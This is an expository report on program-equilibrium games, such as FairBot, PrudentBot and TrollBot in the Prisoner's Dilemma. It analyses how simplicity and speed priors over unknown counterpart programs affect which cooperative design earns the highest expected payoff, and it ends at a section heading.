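# Simplicity priors over unknown counterpart programs in the choice of a cooperative design

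## Games between programs, and priors that favour short programs

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the source code of the other player's program (its counterpart) and then picks a move. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly in search of pairs of programs that enforce each other's cooperation. That search goes well when each designer has a fair idea of what the other will submit. It is much less clear what a designer should do without knowing anything about the counterpart, including who wrote it, in what style, or for what purpose.

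One proposal is to treat the counterpart as a random draw from a simplicity prior, a distribution in which short programs are more likely than long ones, and to submit the program with the highest expected payoff against that draw. Simplicity priors come from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

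The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, once, to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Textbooks label these payoffs T=5 (temptation), R=3 (reward), P=1 (punishment) and S=0 (the sucker's payoff), and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes them as the traditional set. A player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3.

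In the program game built on this dilemma, one player submits a program p and the other a program q. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns an action, p(q) or q(p), and the two actions determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the program game, but no longer the only one.

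The simplest entrants ignore what they read. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. CliqueBot, which Howard and McAfee described in the 1980s and Tennenholtz again in 2004, compares the counterpart's code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. A program can contain a full copy of its own text through a standard trick called quining. Two copies of CliqueBot earn 3 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1 point, so the pair is an equilibrium.

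CliqueBot's weakness is that it depends on the exact text of the other program. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperative AI, gave two examples in a 2026 podcast interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One author might leave an extra space, or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if they differ, defect, else cooperate". The two programs implement the same idea, but both defect because their texts differ. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer raise the same problem for authors from different communities in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Designers who can talk beforehand can avoid the problem by agreeing on a text, but a designer facing an unknown counterpart can't.

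Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that respond to how a counterpart will behave rather than how its code is written. Their FairBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, that the counterpart will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves no falsehoods, no counterpart can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back.

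When two FairBots meet, both find the proofs they are searching for, even though each one's action depends on what it can prove about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that, for any statement S, if a sufficiently strong formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S itself.

Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each program's search would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and S would be true. This reasoning depends only on the programs' code, so Peano Arithmetic can prove that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. No parallel argument leads to defection. FairBot defects when its search fails, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that such a search fails, since that would amount to proving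 its own consistency.

Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument works even when the two FairBots have different source code, including when they are written in different programming languages and, in some cases, when they use different formal systems. It also holds when the length of the proofs is limited, provided the limit is high enough, so a FairBot can be a real program that always stops. Duclaux and colleagues call the length-limited version DupocBot and have rebuilt the theory of such programs in the proof checker Lean.

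FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 3 points when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Its inventors, Barasz and colleagues, dislike this. They argue, with a deliberately silly example, that a cold virus that could mutate into something deadlier but doesn't is in effect a CooperateBot, and nobody repays it by infecting their friends. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds one proof that the counterpart cooperates with it and another that the counterpart defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

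PrudentBot has to run the test against DefectBot in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates, and only a system that assumes Peano Arithmetic is consistent can prove that no such proof exists. With the stronger system, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and is never exploited.

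The payoffs among the five programs follow from their definitions. Each entry is what the program on the left earns against the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

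### No program does best against every counterpart

PrudentBot earns the top payoff, or ties for it, in every column except CliqueBot's. Barasz and colleagues show that no program, not even a refinement of PrudentBot, can do this against every possible counterpart. For any program X, let Y be the program that cooperates with everything except X. Against Y, X earns at most 1 point, while DefectBot earns 5.

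Program Y compares texts, as CliqueBot does, but ruling out such counterparts would avoid little of the problem. Barasz and colleagues define a class of "modal agents", whose actions depend only on what they can prove about the counterpart's behaviour, not on how its code is written. FairBot and PrudentBot belong to this class, but CliqueBot does not. They show that if two modal agents do not act identically against all the others, some third modal agent cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other.

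TrollBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot sensibly defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot. Some other modal agents behave like FairBot but respond only to proofs in very strong systems. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will also miss the chance to cooperate with those that require the strongest systems.

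A designer needs beliefs about the counterpart q, even though the design p will read q's code in full, because the designer must fix p before the meeting. At the meeting p can fit its action to q, but q has also read p, and by then nothing can change what q read. For example, a design can earn 5 points from TrollBot, where PrudentBot earns 1, by cooperating with DefectBot and defecting against TrollBot itself. But it then gets the sucker's payoff of 0, instead of 1, from every DefectBot it meets. Reading code more skilfully doesn't avoid this trade-off, because TrollBot responds to what the design would do against DefectBot. Whether the trade-off is worth making depends on how common the two kinds of counterpart are, which is what a prior specifies.

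Barasz and colleagues called PrudentBot "good enough" among the modal agents one might expect to meet, and wrote that nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. They had no formal version of this reasoning but thought it would be worth finding one.

LaVictoire announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in 2013, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and readers looked for ways to beat PrudentBot. One observed that for any program X there is an environment in which X outscores PrudentBot. This environment is a population of ServantOfX programs, each of which cooperates with the exact code of X and defects against everything else. The discussion then turned to the idea that a good program should score well in some average environment, even if a perverse environment can always defeat it. A reader asked how to define the average, which is the central question of this subject,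 and whether it might be an environment in which the probability of each bot corresponds to the Kolmogorov complexity of its code. The reply restated that no strategy dominates in all environments and did not take up the suggestion.

Others in the thread suggested different ways to set TrollBots aside. One commenter proposed letting programs reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, expecting TrollBots to dwindle from almost any diverse starting population. Another would label a program a troll if it could not survive in a population made up of itself, CooperateBot and DefectBot, reasoning that those two are the simplest bots to describe. A commenter who hoped for a rule that would let designers disregard TrollBots was told that the paper's team had worked on this for a while but found nothing formally satisfactory.

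Any such rule also faces the objection that how often trolls turn up is an empirical question, since people often find certain strategies unfair for reasons that look arbitrary from outside, and unfamiliar intelligences might do the same. This seems right, but a prior is still useful to a designer who has no data on the population, although it cannot replace that data.

### Weighting programs by length

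We can calculate with the reader's suggestion if we suppose that a coin toss determines each bit of a program. A particular program of ℓ bits then has probability 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight. *Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem* (2018) gives this definition and describes a problem with it. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^−n, so the weights at each length sum to 1 and the total over all lengths is infinite, whereas the probabilities in a distribution must sum to 1.

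The standard fix is to allow only a prefix-free set of programs, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. The four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of any prefix-free set add up to at most 1. A language can easily meet this condition by marking where each program ends, as Lisp does with a closing bracket.

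Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity close to a million. The counterpart's code q can therefore be weighted naturally by 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length, or by 2^−K(q). The two weights usually behave similarly but can differ a good deal. For example, a short program followed by a million blank characters gets almost no weight by its length but far more by its Kolmogorov complexity. The reader on LessWrong asked about complexity, but the main definition from here on uses length, which follows from the coin-tossing picture and is simpler to handle.

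These weights come from the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff began in the 1960s. Solomonoff's prior assigns a string x the probability that a randomly typed program produces output beginning with x. In the notation of *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), this is the sum of 2^−ℓ(q) over all programs q whose output begins with x.

One can also build such a prior from hypotheses, by listing every probability distribution that a program can approximate from below, giving the i-th one the weight 2^−K(i), and adding them up. The result is a universal mixture, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses in a theory of learning among several agents. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that this construction and the one based on random code yield exactly the same class of priors.

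The main attraction of a universal mixture is that its starting weights matter less as observations accumulate. If a computable process generates the sequence, the mixture's predictions eventually become accurate. In a one-shot program game, the designer chooses before making any observations from which to learn the frequencies of counterparts, so errors in the prior go uncorrected. This matters especially for the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine shifts every K(x) by at most a fixed constant, which is harmless in the long run of prediction but may be enough to change the best design here.

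Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for x, one would have to check what every shorter program does, and some of those run for ever. Deciding which ones do is the halting problem, which no general method can solve. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) names uncomputability as a major limitation of complexity-weighted scores.

### The expected payoff of a design

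Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) supplies the model for the formula. It rates an agent by its expected performance in every computable environment, with each environment μ weighted by 2^−K(μ), so that simple environments count for more. Put counterparts in place of environments, and the designer's problem is to choose the program p that maximizes

V(p) = Σ_q w(q) · u(p(q), q(p)), with w(q) = 2^−ℓ(q).

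The sum runs over all valid programs q, and u gives the designer's payoff from the two actions: 3 if both programs cooperate, 5 if only the counterpart cooperates, 1 if both defect, and 0 if only the designer's program cooperates. The weights may add up to less than 1, but dividing by their total would scale every design's score equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The one change the substitution makes is that a counterpart can react to how the agent's code would behave elsewhere, or even to the code's exact text, whereas an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense reacts to what the agent does.

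Many short programs never halt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) assumes, like most of the literature, that all programs halt against each other, but that assumption does not hold in a sum over random code. This report therefore counts a program that never returns an action as defecting, which makes every endless loop equivalent to DefectBot from the designer's side. Leaving such programs out and rescaling the remaining weights would make unconditional defectors rarer and could favour a different design.

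When w(q) equals 2^−ℓ(q), the weights are easy to compute, but computing the payoffs still runs into the halting problem. The following argument is a short derivation, not a published result. If a design p always halts, a computer can estimate V(p) by running p against every counterpart of up to n bits, allowing each counterpart n steps, counting those still running as defectors, and ignoring longer ones. As n grows, the estimate never falls. A counterpart that finishes late either defects, which changes nothing, or cooperates, which raises the payoff from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 3. The estimate therefore approaches V(p) from below, but no general method can determine how far it still has to rise, and a design that leads at one value of n may be overtaken at a larger one. Because there are infinitely many candidate designs, there may also be no best one, unless the length of p is capped.

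The formula can also be applied to TrollBot, again through a rough derivation made for this report. If TrollBot and DefectBot are the only counterparts considered, a variant of PrudentBot that provably cooperates with DefectBot scores 4 points more than PrudentBot against TrollBot and 1 point less against DefectBot. The variant therefore does better overall only if w(TrollBot) is more than a quarter of w(DefectBot). Since each extra bit of code halves the weight, TrollBot's code would have to be less than two bits longer than DefectBot's.

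DefectBot returns a constant, while TrollBot has to search for proofs about another program, which takes far more than two extra bits in any ordinary language. If the difference were 100 bits, the expected gain would be smaller than the expected loss by a factor of 2^98. A language with TrollBot as a built-in command would overturn this result, and a full comparison would have to add up the prior weight of all programs that behave like each bot. Still, this is at least the start of a formal reason for setting TrollBots aside. It does not by itself rank the cooperative designs, because their ranking depends mainly on how much weight the prior gives to counterparts that cooperate blindly and to those that cooperate conditionally.

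### How close the literature comes

Nobody seems to have published a paper that puts a simplicity prior over the counterpart's source code and works out which design does best, though a 2026 paper may have gone unnoticed. DiGiovanni and colleagues come closest in form. Each of their players has a probability distribution over the programs the other might submit and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff, which is the formula above with w unspecified. They leave w unspecified so that their results hold for many different beliefs. They study bargaining and show that, under mild assumptions, players always do at least as well by submitting programs that will renegotiate a bad outcome.

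Simplicity priors over opponents appear in work on learning, where agents see each other's moves but not each other's code. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* pits universal learners against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a prior that lets a player learn any opponent's strategy within a very broad class. It avoids the usual simplicity prior, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1, so that prior is not itself a strategy a player could follow. In both papers, agents correct a poor starting guess through experience, which a program that meets its counterpart only once cannot do.

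Research on intelligence tests has populated an environment with agents sampled from a simplicity prior. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the Darwin-Wallace distribution, a method for choosing the other agents in a test of social intelligence. The first generation weights each agent π by 2^−K(π), so very simple agents predominate. Later generations keep the agents that perform well and replace the others.

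The reason for adding selection bears directly on program games. An earlier test drew the other agents' behaviour from a universal distribution alone. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report that those agents were so unsophisticated that it was very difficult to find any social behaviour in them.

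## How the prior spreads its weight over kinds of counterpart

Agents drawn purely by simplicity show so little social behaviour because most of the prior's weight goes to programs that never use what they read. How much remains for FairBot, TrollBot and the rest depends first on whether we count program texts or distinct behaviours, since many different texts can behave in exactly the same way.

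### Texts and behaviours

The prior gives each program q the weight 2^−ℓ(q), which we call its text weight, but the designer's payoff depends only on the program's actions. Different texts can produce the same actions. For example, one CooperateBot returns "cooperate" at once, another adds two numbers first, and another contains a comment. To find how often a design will meet unconditional cooperation, we have to add up the weights of all these texts. A program's behaviour weight is the total text weight of all programs that respond to each design as it does.

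The sum doesn't have to be much larger than its biggest term. Suppose a language uses 8 bits to open a comment, allows one comment per program, and requires comments to form a prefix-free set. The comments' own weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so all the commented versions of a program together weigh at most 1/256 as much as the plain version.

The coding theorem, due to Leonid Levin, extends this to every kind of redundancy. If P(x) is the total weight of all programs that print x and stop, then

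2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ c · 2^−K(x),

where c depends on the reference machine but not on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a string with three shortest programs and four more that are one bit longer, which makes P(x) at least 5 · 2^−K(x). One might expect such multiples to grow without limit as strings get longer. They don't, because a string with many long programs must also have a short one. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) supplies the reason. For any distribution that a program can approximate from below, there is a code whose codeword for x has about −log₂ of x's probability in bits, plus a constant. A high total weight therefore means a short codeword, and the universal machine can treat that codeword as a program for x.

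The theorem covers programs that print something finite and stop, but a behaviour is infinite, because it fixes a response to each of infinitely many designs. This problem disappears if the designer is choosing from a finite list, because a behaviour is then a finite table with one action per design. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) treat functions on a finite set this way in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. In their setting, weighting a function by its complexity gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as adding up the weights of the programs that print it. Their setting is close to program games but not an exact match, because their programs receive the whole list as input, while a counterpart sees only one design.

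Much less is known about complete behaviours. If endless loops count as defection, a behaviour is the set of designs with which the counterpart cooperates. A machine can list this set by running the counterpart on every design in parallel. Conversely, any machine that lists a set of designs can be turned into a counterpart that waits for the design it faces to appear on the list and then cooperates. Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov (2023) prove in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* that if random programs list a set with probability 2^−k, then a single program of at most about 2k bits lists it, improving on Robert Solovay's 1970s bound of 3k. It is not known whether 2k can be reduced to k, as in the coding theorem. So if the shortest program for a behaviour has 100 bits, the behaviour's weight could be anywhere between roughly 2^−100 and 2^−50.

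Péter Gács showed that the theorem also fails for the machines used to define Solomonoff's prior, which may print forever. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* states the slightly weaker bound that does hold.

Replacing the sum by 2^−K is safe in practice when the behaviours are finite tables and their complexities differ by many bits, but not when a decision depends on a small factor in the weights. Whether to give in to TrollBot depended on a factor of four, and the constant c may well be larger than that.

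### Constant, behavioural and textual counterparts

Counterparts differ in whether and how they use the design's source code. Constant programs, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, do not use it. Behavioural programs respond to what the design does, which they determine by proof or simulation. Textual programs, such as CliqueBot, respond to how the code is written.

Barasz and colleagues define the boundary exactly. They call two programs behaviourally equivalent if Peano Arithmetic proves that the two act alike against every agent, and they call a program behavioural if it provably treats equivalent programs alike. All modal agents are behavioural, but CliqueBot is not. Constant programs are trivially behavioural, though it helps to keep them separate. TrollBot may look perverse, but it is behavioural because its action depends only on what the design would do against DefectBot.

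A toy model shows why constant programs take most of the weight. Suppose a random program executes a stream of random instructions, and three kinds matter: "stop" returns an action, "read" fetches part of the design's code, and "branch" makes the next step depend on what the program has fetched. If the three are equally common, a program reaches a "read" before a "stop" half of the time, and after that it reaches a "branch" before a "stop" half of the time. At most a quarter of the weight therefore goes to programs that can respond to the design's code, and the rest goes to constant programs. Constant programs would get less weight in a language where stopping is rare, so they hold most of it in ordinary languages but not necessarily in every language.

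Within the responsive quarter, programs that apply crude tests to the design's text are likely to outweigh all those that reason about its behaviour, including FairBots. A program that cooperates if the first bit of the design's code is 0 needs only a handful of instructions, whereas FairBot needs the axioms of arithmetic, a routine that checks proofs, and a way to refer to its own text. If all that takes 1,000 more bits, FairBot's text weight is smaller by a factor of 2^1000. The crude tests may not matter much to the designer, though, because for each program that cooperates on a 0 there is an equally short one that cooperates on a 1, and their effects on the choice of design roughly cancel out.

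That cancellation depends on a symmetry between the two actions, which has less welcome effects elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues define the transpose of a program as the same program with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped everywhere in its source. If the language's names for the two actions are equally long, a program and its transpose have the same text weight. The transpose of DupocBot, their length-limited FairBot, is CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the counterpart defects. They settle an open problem by proving that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. A symmetric prior therefore gives DupocBot the same weight as a program it exploits.

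TrollBot also has a twin, made by swapping the actions in its code. The twin defects if it can prove that the design defects against CooperateBot, and cooperates otherwise, so it punishes the exploitation of trusting counterparts. It is as short as TrollBot and looks much more like something a person would write, which matters to anyone who dismisses TrollBot as unnatural.

Endless loops break the symmetry, because a random program can easily fall into one by accident, and this adds only to DefectBot's behaviour weight.

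### The cost of naming a design

Some textual counterparts single out one design p, either by cooperating only with p, as ServantOfX does, or by defecting only against p. A short derivation, which is not a published result, shows how much weight the prior gives them.

The shortest description of p has K(p) bits. We can turn it into a servant of p by adding instructions that produce the text of p, compare it with the code of the design, cooperate if they match, and defect if they don't. These instructions take a fixed number of bits, a, so this servant has weight 2^−a · 2^−K(p). The total weight of all servants of p also has an upper bound. We can recover p from any servant by running it on all designs in parallel until it cooperates with one, which takes a fixed number of bits, b, of extra instructions. Each servant together with these instructions is a program that prints p, and by the coding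 theorem all such programs together weigh at most c · 2^−K(p) for some constant c. The servants of p therefore weigh at most c · 2^b · 2^−K(p) in total, so their total weight is 2^−K(p) up to a constant factor.

The same count holds for programs that punish only p, provided they halt. The argument does not cover a punisher that defects by looping forever, because no search can confirm that it will never answer. For some designs, such a punisher may be much shorter than K(p) bits.

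Everitt and colleagues published a closely parallel result about optimization. A needle-in-a-haystack function is 0 everywhere except at a single point, the needle, where it is 1. A servant of p is such a function over designs, with p as the needle. Describing a needle function takes a constant number of bits for the kind of function, plus enough bits to locate the needle. If the needle is at the first point of the search space, a constant number of bits is enough however large the space is, but in a space of size N, some other positions need at least log₂ N − 1 bits. Everitt and colleagues show that such functions cannot be simpler than their needles by using the same recovery trick, in which a fixed procedure recovers the needle's position from the function.

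Simple designs are therefore the easiest to reward and to punish. A designer can reduce this exposure by adding a comment of 100 random bits, which leaves the design's behaviour unchanged but raises K(p) by about 100 and so cuts the weight of counterparts that single it out for reward or punishment by a factor of about 2^100. The comment cannot reduce that weight to zero. For every computable search method, Everitt and colleagues construct a worst-case function that is only a constant number of bits more complex than the method, so the function always has some weight, though they note that the guaranteed weight may be as small as 2^−100 for a method of 100 bits. The worst counterpart for a given design has a similar guaranteed minimum weight.

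TrollBot's code never mentions p. It contains a proof search and the text of DefectBot, so its length is the same whichever design it meets, and this one short program defects against every design that defects against DefectBot. Adding random comments to a design gives no protection, because TrollBot's move doesn't depend on the design's wording. TrollBot is probably a bigger danger to PrudentBot than all of PrudentBot's personal enemies combined. Those enemies must describe PrudentBot, and any description of it must include a proof search, the text of DefectBot, a second test and a reference to itself, which is already more than the whole of TrollBot.

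Behavioural programs are also sometimes longer because they name another program. Barasz and colleagues define JustBot, which cooperates with a design if it can prove that the design cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot has to contain FairBot's code. FairBot is fairly simple to name, and naming DefectBot, as PrudentBot and TrollBot both do, adds almost no length.

### WaitFairBot and the slow tail

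Numbers take few bits to specify, so the prior's weights fall off very slowly across some infinite families of counterparts. The clearest case is WaitFairBot_K, which Barasz and colleagues introduced to show that a design can fail against a counterpart that is merely slow.

PA+1 is the stronger system that PrudentBot uses in its second test, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the design cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. The consistency condition is true, but PA+K cannot prove it, so no system up to PA+K can prove that WaitFairBot_K ever cooperates. A design that reasons in those systems has difficulty distinguishing WaitFairBot_K from DefectBot.

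A modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K for large enough K, though Barasz and colleagues only sketch the proof. Neither program exploits the other, since both defect and earn 1 point instead of the 3 they could have earned. It follows from the definitions that a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+n reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K exactly when n is greater than K. Ordinary FairBot has n = 0, so it does not reach mutual cooperation with any WaitFairBot_K.

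The code of WaitFairBot_K is a fixed text plus the number K. Writing K so that the machine can tell where it ends takes about log₂ K + 2 log₂ log₂ K bits. Apart from a factor shared by the whole family, the weight of WaitFairBot_K is therefore near 1/(K (log₂ K)²). The total weight of all members beyond n is about 0.7/log₂ n, so a designer has to square n to halve the weight that remains. About 7% of the family's weight lies beyond K = 1,000, and about 3.5% beyond K = 1,000,000.

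Stronger proof search therefore helps little. Going from PA+1,000 to PA+1,000,000 gains cooperation from another 3.5% of a family in which every member is longer than FairBot and so has less weight. The estimate is also generous, because it assumes that large numbers need long descriptions. Some, such as 10^(10^10), take only a few symbols in any language with exponents, so the true tail is even heavier. Among modal agents, only designs that cooperate with DefectBot can get the whole family to cooperate, and this looks like a bad tradeoff because DefectBot is so much more common.

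Simulation also produces slow tails. A commenter in the 2013 LessWrong discussion described a family in which level 0 is CooperateBot, and level N simulates the design's play against level N−1 and copies the design's move. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, PrudentBot defects back, and the same happens at every higher level. A stronger proof system does not help here. A design that defected against level 0 and cooperated with all the others would earn 3 points instead of 1 at each level from 2 upward, but 0 at level 1.

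### Charging for running time

So far a program's weight has depended only on its length, not on how long it runs. This makes proof search seem to need much less computation than it does. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that two length-limited FairBots can cooperate even if their limits differ. FairBot_k looks for proofs of up to k characters, and its code has to include k, which takes about log₂ k bits. If k is too small to complete any proof, FairBot_k always defects, so its weight counts towards DefectBot's behaviour weight. If two FairBots needed limits of at least a million characters to cooperate, a prior that encodes k in the same way as K above would put only about 3.5% of FairBots' weight on limits that large.

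Levin's complexity measure, Kt, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length, so doubling the running time adds as much as one more bit of code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar idea to prediction. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) compare it with their own variant, which gives a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps the weight 2^−ℓ/t. They show that Schmidhuber's original is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the weight 2^−2ℓ/t, which counts length twice.

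Nobody seems to have applied these weights to program games, but their rough effects are easy to work out. Suppose FairBot_k tries every string of up to k characters in an alphabet of 64. Each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 64, or 2^6, so a failed search with k = 1,000 takes at least 2^6000 steps. Dividing by t lowers the weight 2^−ℓ/t by the same factor. Under the original prior, the limit of 1,000 lowered the weight by a factor of only about 2^17, because writing it down takes about 17 bits.

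FairBot incurs the full running-time penalty only when it defects, because a successful search stops at the first proof. If the shortest proof that the design cooperates has 50 characters, the penalty is around 300 bits. FairBots therefore get more weight when the design's cooperation is easier to prove. This means a time-penalized prior is not a fixed distribution over counterparts, unless the designer measures running times against some standard list of designs.

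Simulation is much faster. Simulating a design takes about as long as running it directly, plus some overhead, so a simulator that meets CooperateBot finishes almost at once. Two naive simulators that meet will simulate each other forever, as Duclaux and colleagues note in explaining why they work with proofs. The original prior counts such a pair as defecting, while a penalty on running time gives the counterpart no weight. The penalty also gives no weight to any other program that loops forever, which removes DefectBot's extra weight over CooperateBot.

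The levels of copied play avoid the infinite regress by counting down to CooperateBot. Against a design that also simulates, level N may need N nested simulations. Dividing its weight by N cuts the share of weight beyond level 1,000 from about 7% to roughly 1 in 100,000. WaitFairBot_K loses even more weight if its proofs have to spell out K nested statements about consistency, since each extra character in a proof multiplies the search by 64.

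Penalizing running time can also reverse the ranking of programs that punish a design. A program that punishes one particular design only has to compare two texts, which is quick if it stores the design's code in full, whereas TrollBot has to search for proofs. For a design of a few hundred bits, the text-comparing program could easily outweigh a TrollBot that searches proofs of up to 1,000 characters, although the original prior may well rank them the other way round.

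These priors also let a designer approximate the expected payoff despite the halting problem. Filan and colleagues prove that, in their variant, everything that takes more than t steps to compute has a total weight of at most 1/t. This is because the factor 1/t applies to each program, and the remaining weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. In a program game, a designer can therefore run every counterpart for t steps, ignore those that have not answered, and be wrong about the expected payoff by at most 5/t points, before any rescaling of the weights. The calculation is still infeasible in practice, because an error below 0.01 requires 500 steps, which is enough to read programs of up to 500 bits, and there can be around 2^500 of those.

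How heavily the prior should penalize running time depends on where counterparts come from. If they must answer within a fixed limit on computation, some penalty makes sense. But the estimates for proof search assume blind enumeration, which no competent programmer would use. A good theorem prover is a longer program but avoids most of that running time, and it would keep far more weight than these estimates imply.

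## Which cooperator earns most against the simplest counterparts

Constant programs hold most of the prior's weight, and programs that reason about the design hold very little. To find which design this favours, we can reduce the population to four counterparts and add up the payoffs by hand. Let a, d, f and t be the behaviour weights of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and TrollBot. Unless credited to a named author, the results below are short derivations, not published results.

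| Design | CooperateBot (a) | DefectBot (d) | FairBot (f) | TrollBot (t) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3a + 3f + 3t |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5a + d + f + t |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3a + d + 3f + t |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5a + d + 3f + t |

FairBot earns 2f − 2a more than DefectBot, so it does better only if f > a. That requires conditional cooperators to be more common than programs that simply return "cooperate", which is hard to arrange in any ordinary programming language. PrudentBot earns 2f more than DefectBot and 2a more than FairBot, whatever the weights are. It earns less than CooperateBot only if 2t > 2a + d, which would require a great many TrollBots.

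PrudentBot collects both gains because it checks how the counterpart treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent cannot collect both without consulting some third program. If an agent looks only at how the counterpart treats it, and Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then Peano Arithmetic also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot. Such an agent has to give up either the 2a or the 2f, and it should defect when a is much larger than f.

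### The size of the reward for cooperating

Suppose CooperateBot and DefectBot take 4 bits each and FairBot takes 12, which is very generous to FairBot. Then a = d = 1/16 and f = 1/4096. If we leave out TrollBot, DefectBot earns 0.3752, FairBot 0.2507 and PrudentBot 0.3757. DefectBot earns about 0.12 points more than FairBot, while PrudentBot earns only about 0.0005 more than DefectBot.

The reward for conditional cooperation is positive, but it halves with each extra bit in the programs that give it. If FairBot were 1,000 bits longer than DefectBot, PrudentBot's lead would be about 10^−302 points.

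But FairBot is probably not the shortest program that gives this reward. A program could run the design on the program's own code and return whatever the design returned. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld called this a naive but intuitive approach, which fails only when two such programs meet. This copier needs an instruction for running other code and a reference to itself, but no axioms or proof checker. DefectBot earns 1 against it, and FairBot and PrudentBot earn 3, so its weight counts towards f. In a language with a built-in command for running code, a gap of 8 bits between DefectBot and the shortest conditional cooperator is not absurd.

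The prior also contains three variants of FairBot that are just as short and so have the same weight. They replace "cooperate" with "defect" in what FairBot tries to prove, in how it responds to a proof, or in both. Like FairBot, each takes one action if it finds a proof and the opposite action if it doesn't.

| The counterpart looks for a proof that the design | On finding one, it | DefectBot earns | FairBot earns | PrudentBot earns |
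|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates (FairBot) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| cooperates | defects | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| defects | defects (CupodBot) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The entries follow from the provability logic that Barasz and colleagues use, with no limit on proof length. The last row is surprising because its counterpart rewards defection, yet FairBot and PrudentBot earn nothing extra by defecting against it. DefectBot's defection is easy to prove, but FairBot's depends on a failed proof search, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that the search fails.

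Across all four programs, DefectBot earns 12 points and the other two earn 14 each. PrudentBot's lead is still 2f, so the simple table gives the right answer even though it omits three of the relatives.

### What can cancel the reward

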